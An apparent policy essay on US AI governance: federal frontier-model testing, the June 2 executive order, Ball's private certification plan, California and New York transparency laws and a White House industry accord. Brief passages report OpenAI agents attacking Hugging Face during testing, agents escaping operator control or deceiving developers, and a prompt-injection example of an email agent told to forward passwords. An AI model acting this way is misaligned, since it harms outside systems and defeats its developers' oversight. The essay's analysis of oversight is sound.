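In the same testimony Hammond called export controls on AI chips "imperative". The Cold War controls are the natural comparison, though he did not mention them. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a body called CoCom to keep common lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. Any member could veto an exception. Despite the controls, in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The allies dissolved CoCom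 in 1994.

Soviet computers stayed years behind American ones, even though Soviet engineers copied Western designs. Export controls probably contributed, but so did a planned economy in which factories had little reason to improve their products. China's chipmakers and AI labs compete hard with one another, so the Soviet failure is weak evidence that controls will hold China back for as long. Western companies also sold little to the Soviet Union, whereas China is one of the largest chip markets, so allies lose more sales by cooperating with the controls.

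### The Atomic Energy Acts

Pham omits the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 from his precedents, although no other Cold War law gave the government so much control over a new technology. The act transferred the Manhattan Project's plants to a civilian commission and allowed only the government to own fissile material, such as plutonium, or the facilities that made it in quantity. It also treated information about nuclear weapons and fissile material as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it, until the commission declassified it.

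Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by letting companies build and own reactors with a federal license, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The same commission promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, a conflict of interest that lasted until Congress split the commission in 1974.

An AI version of the 1946 law would bar companies from owning frontier models or publishing their methods. Hammond's 2023 proposal to confine the largest training runs to government data centers came fairly close. An AI version of the 1954 law would let a company train and sell a model once it had satisfied a regulator that the model was safe. That rule is precautionary, which helps explain why conservatives who admire Apollo and DARPA seldom ask for it. Their other goals also conflict with the atomic precedent. Hammond told the House that "de facto regulatory prohibitions" had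 cut short the development of nuclear energy, and he wanted American open models to spread around the world, which secrecy would prevent.

There are good reasons to reject a government monopoly on AI like the one created for atomic energy in 1946. The government would have to take frontier models from their owners. Models would also be harder to control than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and guard, because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them.

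The 1954 licensing system is harder to dismiss, because Congress designed it for private companies. Critics say it made reactors slow and expensive to build. Supporters can point out that no accident at an American commercial reactor has caused a confirmed radiation death among the public. Someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a country with a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear-armed state needs to explain why the most powerful models should face lighter rules than a reactor.

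### China's vouchers and provinces

Hammond's most detailed account of industrial policy for AI is about China. In *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (American Affairs, summer 2026), he and a coauthor argue that China regulates software closely but subsidizes infrastructure, while the United States does almost the reverse.

Beijing sets priorities, and provinces compete to carry them out because local officials win promotion through visible results. A national AI fund of $8.2 billion requires provinces to contribute their own money. Cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of a company's cost of renting computers to train models. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, has offered up to $1.1 million. These vouchers are bounties in Hamilton's sense. Another program sends computing work from the crowded coast to western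 provinces with cheap power and land.

The bidding also wastes money, because officials tend to copy one another. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Public money has not given China an advantage in computing either. Guizhou, a poor mountain province that specializes in data centers, has more than 50 of them, with a combined capacity equal to about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to the essay, that is a quarter of what xAI controls at its Colossus site, and American export controls are partly to blame for China's shortage.

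Hammond and his coauthor give two conflicting explanations for Guizhou's success. They first write that central planning "forces" western provinces to specialize, but later that the successful ones found their roles without instructions from Beijing. The lesson for the United States depends on which is true. Washington would have to direct where data centers go if planning made Guizhou successful, but would mostly have to let companies build in suitable places if the cause was cheap hydropower and a mild climate.

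They do not recommend copying China, and they concede that a similar system might strike Americans as "incoherent or tyrannical in its overreach". Their most concrete suggestion is to put very large data centers on western federal land near power lines and fiber-optic cables. Yu and colleagues also advise against copying China, writing that America should take "not its methods but its attitude".

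Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* supports part of Hammond's warning, finding that Chinese state intervention now reaches almost every major sector and is speeding up the country's dominance in trade. That is good evidence that China can build manufacturing industries, though not that it can build AGI. According to American Affairs, Beijing has not settled on AGI as its goal, and perhaps the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. The government's plan calls for AI to reach 70 percent of six key areas of the economy and government by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. If Hammond is right that China could win by adopting AI faster, a program to bring AI into American factories and hospitals would address that threat more directly than a race to AGI.

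## The government's role in testing frontier models

Many conservatives who oppose licensing AI models accept federal tests of what the models can do, such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a weapon. These structured tests, called evaluations, give officials information without forbidding anything, so a company that disagrees with the result can still release its model.

Federal agencies can also judge some answers that labs cannot. Nuclear weapon designs are secret by law, so a lab's staff can't properly check a model's detailed description of one, but government weapons scientists can. The NSA knows about unpublished software flaws, which helps it judge whether an attack devised by a model would work against a well-defended target. This argument covers weapons and cyberattacks, but private testers can judge just as well whether a model writes good contracts.

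People who expect AGI also value testing because it gives advance notice of what models can do. Hammond wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence had become "an urgent question of national readiness", and agencies can prepare for a model's abilities only after someone has measured them.

### How an evaluation runs

A typical evaluation goes through these steps:

1. **Access.** The developer lets evaluators use the model, often before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what a criminal could get from it after finding a way around the refusals.
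2. **Tasks.** Evaluators write questions or build exercises, such as a practice network to break into. They keep these from developers, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score well whether or not it has the ability.
3. **Trials.** The model attempts each task, usually several times because its answers vary. Evaluators may give the same tasks to other models, or to people working without AI.
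4. **Scoring.** Experts or software grade the results. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explained why the final result is not enough for agents. An agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way.
5. **Report.** Evaluators send their findings to the developer and to other agencies, and sometimes publish them.

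In weapons tests, evaluators mostly want to measure a model's "uplift", or how much it helps people beyond what they could do without it. On November 24, the government asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Measuring uplift directly takes many people. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a laboratory task with only a search engine, and 20 percent complete it with the model. That doubling would be alarming, but with 50 people in each group it could plausibly be luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, evaluators would need about 200 people in each group. They would struggle to recruit and test 400 novices in a month.

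Question sets are a quicker way to test models. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, worked with the government's testing center to build one called DualChem. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The roughly 30 models Scale tested got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67 percent. Models often recognized that a question had dangerous uses and answered it anyway. The scores measure models' knowledge of chemistry, but a novice who receives a correct answer may still be unable to act on it in a laboratory.

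If a test result is alarming, the government can respond without a licensing law. It can ask the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, warn the agencies and utilities that attackers might target, or refuse to buy the model.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the institute's testing program as a counterpart to those of the safety institutes in Britain and the European Union. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, MeriTalk reported. That November the institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which brings together experts from across the government. These experts can take part in evaluations and regularly give the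 evaluators feedback.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety," but the voluntary testing continued. A month later, the AI Action Plan made the center responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks and examining Chinese models for security flaws and political influence. Ball, the plan's main drafter, helped give CAISI its new role.

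On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. All five companies agreed to testing before and after release, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

In the same announcement, NIST stated that the center had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on advanced models that remained unreleased. It did not publish a list. The announcement also covers assessments after release and other research, although news reports sometimes treat all 40 as tests before release. The figure is good evidence that the center has been busy, but it does not show how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of them.

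### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center did publish a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek in the fall of 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported these results:

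- **Cost:** GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.
- **Security:** DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that would divert it from the user's task. For example, an agent summarizing someone's email might come across a message telling it to forward passwords.
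- **Political content:** on politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers that echoed the Chinese Communist Party.

The security result matters most to a company choosing a model, but the company would also need the underlying rates, because a ratio can mislead. A model is 12 times as likely as another to follow a malicious instruction whether the rates are 12 percent and 1 percent or 60 percent and 5 percent, yet the two cases call for different precautions.

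The evaluators also worked for a department that wanted a particular answer. In the NIST announcement, Lutnick said the report made it clear "that American AI dominates". This does not discredit the measurements, and outsiders can check whether the comparison was fair because the center named the models and described the tests.

### Mythos and the order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of organizations. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that Anthropic later expanded the group from roughly 50 to 200, and it credits Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI. Explaining the order that followed, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that such models can find unknown flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out complex attacks with little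 human help.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball described the reaction among senior officials as "Oh my God, we gotta do something about this." He thought they were reinventing parts of the Action Plan, such as technical expertise in government and third-party testing, without having read it closely.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days. It also adds the Commerce Department to the list of agencies to consult.

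*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) in charge. They had 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense. This process also sets the secret threshold for a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. The NSA's director determines which models have crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

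The second was a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to those partners, which may be well before the public release.

The order describes the review as voluntary, though some news reports called it mandatory. The order also bars reading the section as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only that section and leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. Ten days later, the administration used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model.

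The new review overlaps with the Commerce Department's testing program but differs from it in several ways:

| | Commerce Department agreements | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test | CAISI and the developer | The NSA's director decides which models count as covered |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
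| Public information | Some methods and, until June 2026, some results | The order itself, but neither the threshold nor the framework |

Biden's 2023 order was compulsory, but its threshold was published, so any company could check whether its model was covered. Under Trump's voluntary order, a developer has to ask the NSA. A developer that disliked the answer could not sue under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

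In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, identified other weaknesses in the order. A major developer could decline to take part, and the order provides no new money. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers a valuable target.

A review shortly before release would also come too late to prevent accidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. According to the show notes for Ball's interview, labs' most important decisions will increasingly be about models they use internally. The framework allows developers to consult the government earlier but doesn't require it.

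### An unpublished framework

The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the August deadline but did not release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but does not require the framework to be secret. An official told Axios that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone.

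Officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4 (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Smaller labs that were not at the meeting could not tell whether they would be asked to take part, or whether their larger competitors would get early access to one another's models as trusted partners.

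Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest account of the framework, based on unnamed sources. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Models under review would be kept in high-security facilities with detailed logs of who used them, and several officials, rather than one office, would conduct the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model produces more accurate results, but leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

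The framework excludes open models. This fits the administration's support for open source and avoids the objection Ball raised against SB 1047. But early testing is more valuable for an open model than a closed one, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The exclusion does limited harm for now, since open models lag behind the best closed ones.

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI, the government's civilian testing center, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center also lost two directors in a few months. Collin Burns lasted only days in April. The Associated Press reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned, but Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman's letter to the Commerce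 Department, cited public reports that the White House had ousted both men.

In the autumn the center got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It still publishes methods and advice, which are useful to developers but do not show the public how any particular model performed. In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control, including how to shut them down and when to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The draft on uplift followed in November.

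The administration has also turned to the companies. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), six companies signed the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence in September, which includes hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026. The article says officials and labs discussed the accord at a December meeting with the Super Intelligence Force. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press story what role that leaves for government testing. One reasonable answer is that auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, while the government tests for dangers that only people with secret knowledge can recognize.

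### Ball's warning about a government monopoly

Ball gave the most developed conservative criticism of the order in his June interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He was about to join OpenAI, whose models the NSA would review. He feared that the government would test models the public has never heard of against undisclosed standards, then secretly restrict some of their capabilities. He said a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", no matter who was president.

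Ball also thought secrecy would lead to worse decisions. He compared a society to a computer with many processors, in which researchers, companies, legislators and ordinary users all work out how to handle a new technology at the same time. A classified program, he argued, leaves that work to a few busy officials. He guessed that about 20 people were improvising the rules and that 15 of them knew little about AI. He praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and did not blame the officials, but he wanted Congress involved and more of the work done in public.

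Ball's new job gave him a reason to favor wide access to frontier models, since OpenAI makes money by selling access. He said he had criticized the order when Trump signed it, about two weeks before he announced he was joining OpenAI, but he may already have been considering the job. His argument is consistent with his earlier writing on concentrated power and open models, so it deserves an answer on its merits.

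The order does not create the monopoly Ball fears, because labs can still announce their models, hire private testers and publish the results. Its nondisclosure rules are conditions on the government's access to a developer's model. METR could still publish its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. Ball's claim is better read as a prediction about what secret testing will lead to. His argument about poor decisions applies better to the existing program, because outside experts cannot correct a threshold they haven't seen.

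### What to keep secret

Publishing every test and result would be a mistake. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company would help attackers. Developers would also be less willing to hand over unreleased models if competitors could read about them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill.

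A secret threshold is also harder to evade, though this matters little in a voluntary program, where a developer can avoid review by not taking part. If the threshold were a published cyber score, an AI developer could try to stay just below it, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the chip limits.

Most of these reasons justify withholding the test questions and the details of successful attacks, but not every method and result. In 2025 the center published its DeepSeek comparison, and in July 2026 NIST started a program that tests models on data it withholds from developers. Civilian agencies can evidently protect a test without classifying the whole program.

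Several critics want more disclosure. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) called for public, standardized tests because AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. Taylor set up the Commerce Department's testing center and now runs an AI company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith" alone. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that a lawsuit in September challenged the agencies over the undisclosed framework, amid allegations that it could conceal manipulation of AI models. The allegations remain unproven, but the administration cannot easily rebut them while it keeps the framework private.

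Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a case that fits more easily with conservative priorities. In his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), released on June 30, he asked the White House about the reported order to stop publishing and argued that evaluating frontier models would matter more as every industry adopted them. The letter's footnotes cite the center's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. American companies that learn about security flaws in a Chinese model can avoid buying it without a government ban.

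Car safety testing is a partial model for AI testing. Federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data, which lets buyers compare cars. Unlike crash test data, some AI test results could help an attacker, so the comparison supports publishing scores more than full transcripts.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest that a civilian tester would not have. It defends American networks but spies on foreign ones, often through unpatched software flaws. If a model under review finds a new flaw, the agency has a reason to keep it secret for espionage instead of reporting it. The June order partly addresses this by putting the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the discovery and repair of flaws, although the NSA advises on that too.

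Moving the work to a civilian agency would not by itself make it independent. The Associated Press found that officials recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress its findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring it more attention and money. The center needs more money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress could give it a larger budget, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish a summary of each evaluation once the model is on sale. The NSA could still judge the attacks that only its experts understand.

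## Private governance and transparency rules

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not whether its developer watches for criminal customers, fixes known flaws or keeps its own agents contained. Ball would have private organizations, rather than a federal agency, check these practices. The state would license the organizations, and developers could choose whether to take part.

### How Ball's framework works

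Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an exchange in which a lab accepts outside audits and gains protection from certain lawsuits:

1. Congress or a state legislature creates a commission to license private certifiers. A federal commission would include the heads of technical agencies such as NIST, along with outside experts appointed by Congress and the president.
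2. Each certifier publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer chooses a certifier and applies. No developer has to.
4. The certifier checks the developer against the standards and audits it once a year.
5. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. (A tort is a wrongful act, other than a breach of contract, that injures someone or damages their property.) The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
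6. The certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks the standards. The commission reviews each certifier periodically and can revoke the license of one that ignores violations.

Ball took the idea of competing regulators largely from a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Competition is supposed to keep compliance costs low and let certifiers specialize, for example in open models. Ball asks why people who dislike monopolies assume that government should have one on regulation. He also doubts that Congress would fund a good agency. He points out that Congress left the Bureau of Industry and Security short of money and dependent on old computer systems, even though both parties supported the chip export controls it enforces.

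The certificate would cover a company's practices as a whole, because developers now change their models almost weekly. Ball told Wiblin that the right comparison is bank supervision, in which examiners give a bank a list of problems to fix. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, approves each drug before sale.

### A hospital's lawsuit

Suppose criminals use a lab's model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $40 million. The criminals are out of reach abroad, so the hospital sues the lab. The hospital's chances depend on whether the lab is certified and how much legal protection the legislature gave certified labs. Ball prefers full protection but says lawmakers could offer a weaker "rebuttable presumption" that a certified lab took reasonable care.

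| | No certificate | Certificate with full protection | Certificate with a presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital must prove | The lab took less than reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable loss | The lab was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | The lab took less than reasonable care, with evidence strong enough to overcome the presumption |
| Who pays if it succeeds | The lab or its insurer | The lab or its insurer | The lab or its insurer |
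| Who pays if it fails | The hospital or its insurer | The hospital or its insurer | The hospital or its insurer |

If the lab had no certificate, and an employee overlooked a warning from its monitoring software about the criminals' account, that might be enough for a jury to find the lab negligent. Ball cites estimates that only about half of tort compensation reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs, so the hospital might keep $20 million of a $40 million award.

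Under full protection, one overlooked warning would probably not be enough for the hospital to get compensation from the lab. The hospital would need evidence of something much worse, for instance that the lab had switched off its monitoring to save money and told the certifier the monitoring was still running.

A certificate would not protect a lab from liability for its own accidents. Ball's paper gives the example of a model that escapes during an internal test and harms outsiders. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was close to this, and under Ball's framework Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over it even if OpenAI were certified.

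The framework has no plan for compensating people like the hospital's owners. Ball contrasts the waste in ordinary lawsuits with the federal vaccine injury program, which delivers about 85 percent of its money to victims. But Congress paired that program's limits on lawsuits with a tax on each vaccine dose that pays for the injuries. A similar charge on certified labs would make his exchange fairer.

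### Lenient certifiers

Labs would choose their certifiers and probably pay them, so a certifier could attract business by being lax. Ball expects the threat of revocation to prevent this. If a lax certifier lets one lab cause a major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's license, and every other lab it certified loses protection too. Careful labs therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. To keep certifiers independent, he suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

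Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to revoke the agencies' registration, but it let the three largest keep theirs because too many investors depended on their ratings. A certifier that covered most of the frontier labs would be just as hard to punish, because revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

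Waiting for a disaster is also a poor way to discover that a certifier is lax. Suppose bad oversight raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Even then, there is a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. The commission would have to catch lax certifiers by re-examining some of the labs they had approved, which takes expert staff and money. Ball's doubts about whether Congress would fund an AI regulator also apply to this commission. His safeguard could work with several certifiers and a well-funded commission, but the threat of revocation is not enough by itself.

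### Weaker incentives for labs

Ball defends the liability shield by arguing that the law already protects companies whose products almost everyone uses. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the swindler used a telephone. He imagines a world of apes where one finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything anybody does with it. He also worries that victims will sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese agent Manus, for example, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and he thinks an injured Westerner would sue Anthropic regardless of who was most at fault.

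Unlike a power company, which cannot tell whether a customer is charging a phone or running a scam, an AI company that hosts its own model can monitor requests, refuse them and close the account. Ball's paper itself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a frontier lab should provide. The comparison with a phone or power company fits open models better, since their developers cannot see how people use them.

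As Ball has said, lawsuits are a poor way to deal with an engineered pandemic, so for the worst disasters the shield might not matter much and an audit could do more good. The shield weakens incentives more in cases like the hospital's, where a lab could afford to pay damages but would want to avoid it. A presumption of care would keep more of the deterrent in those cases. By September 2025 Ball seemed more favorable to lawsuits, since Wiblin's summary of their interview lists liability as a powerful incentive where direct regulation would be premature.

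The framework also depends on the threat of lawsuits to attract labs. If courts decided that developers are not liable to the victims of their customers' crimes, labs would not need the protection a certificate offers, and few would pay for an audit to get one.

### A commission that becomes a regulator

Ball wants to keep the licensing commission from gradually starting to tell labs what to do. He would let it license certifiers, investigate them and revoke their licenses, but not write general rules. The commission could consider only physical injury and loss of property. If lawmakers also wanted certifiers to check for racial bias, they would have to give certified labs some protection from civil rights suits. Each new duty would require a new immunity in this way, which should make legislators more reluctant to add duties.

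These limits would not stop informal pressure. A certifier whose license is up for renewal will listen when a commissioner suggests a new requirement, even if the commission has no power to impose it. But a lab that found the demands excessive could give up its certificate and face any lawsuits without it. That right to leave is the most convincing of Ball's safeguards, provided the program stays voluntary.

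### The Ball and Kokotajlo proposal

Transparency rules burden developers less than certification does. Developers must disclose their safety practices or accidents, but they do not need anyone's approval to build or release a model.

In October 2024 Ball proposed such rules in *Time* magazine with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the "AI 2027" scenario. Kokotajlo was far more worried than Ball about losing control of AI. They agreed on four measures:

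- A lab would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, even in a model it had not released.
- It would publish the goals and principles it trained its models to follow.
- It would publish its reasons for believing its models were safe, so that outside experts could criticize them.
- Employees who reported dangerous practices would have legal protection.

Kokotajlo and Ball could both support disclosure because its usefulness did not depend on either man's forecast being right. It provides an early warning if AI is as dangerous as Kokotajlo fears, and the evidence helps Ball argue against stricter rules if it is not. Wiblin's summary of the 2025 interview also includes a proposal that labs report how often their models follow the published principles.

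### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California adopted part of this approach in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the law requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A safety framework explains how a company tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Both laws place their heaviest duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations.

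| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Largely the same |
| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
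| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and followed California's text more closely. This turned a precautionary rule into a transparency rule, which is why Ball could speak well of it.

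The fines are small for such companies. At its reported 2025 revenue, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 40 minutes. The laws rely more on embarrassment and on the risk that a false public statement will be used against a company in a lawsuit.

Neither law guarantees that a safety framework is any good. Developers write their own frameworks, and one that promises little is easy to follow. SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to Chinese spies without having to tell California. Because the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

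SB 53 does less than Ball and Kokotajlo wanted about models that stay inside the lab. Large developers send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally to the state, but the public may not see them. A lab could therefore have a model much more capable than anything on sale, and outside the lab only a few state officials would know about the dangers.

### From disclosure to audits

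Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab follows its published framework. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). California instead regulates auditors without requiring developers to use them, under two bills Newsom signed on September 9, 2026.

AB 1405 requires California to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could establish whether a lab follows its SB 53 framework, but not whether the framework is strict enough.

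The registry comes with fairly strict rules on independence, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not:

- take a job if a financial or business interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity;
- evaluate their own earlier work;
- assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months.

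They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. These rules would prevent some of the close ties between auditors and their clients that make lenient certification likely, though auditors would still depend on those clients for fees.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the registry, for "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an organization needs relevant expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies it assesses, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's Democratic author. The law also sets up working groups to identify suitable safety standards.

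The bill and Ball's framework both came out of the nonprofit Fathom. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses names Fathom as the organization behind SB 813, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his paper. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes what appears to be an earlier version, which would have given certified developers a legal presumption in their favor in civil suits. The final law offers less protection. Mondaq reports only that an audit can help reduce a company's liability. Californians keep more of their right to sue than they would under Ball's plan, but labs have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

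Republicans did not adopt the idea as their own. Both senators who voted against SB 813 in the Appropriations Committee were Republicans, although private certification is supposed to appeal to people who distrust government agencies. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, also opposed the bill. Xinhua reported that the group feared a California-specific auditing system while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Large companies can usually afford audits more easily than small ones, so OpenAI's support does not show that the laws won't hurt competition.

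On September 18, nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of their deadlines up by about a year. According to Mondaq, the order also raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier labs and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Neither was a legal requirement yet. But Ball had warned that a licensing body might expand its mission, and Newsom was already considering a larger mission before the first verification organization had opened.

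Illinois's approach is harder for a lab to avoid because it requires an audit, and a company with something to hide will not volunteer for one. California's independence rules would make a required audit more credible. A large lab subject to both states' laws could use the same registered auditor for both, which would reduce the burden of the patchwork of state laws that conservatives complain about.

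### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of voluntary commitments. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full:

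- **Internal controls** to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** to make sure the controls work and to fix any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
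- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from the teams and auditors and see that the company corrects what they find.

The Accord adopts the private audits of Ball's framework but leaves out most of what was supposed to make them reliable. No public body licenses the auditors. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a lab with weak controls could pass. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the results or send them to the government, so customers and investors who might punish a lab for failing an audit may never learn that it failed.

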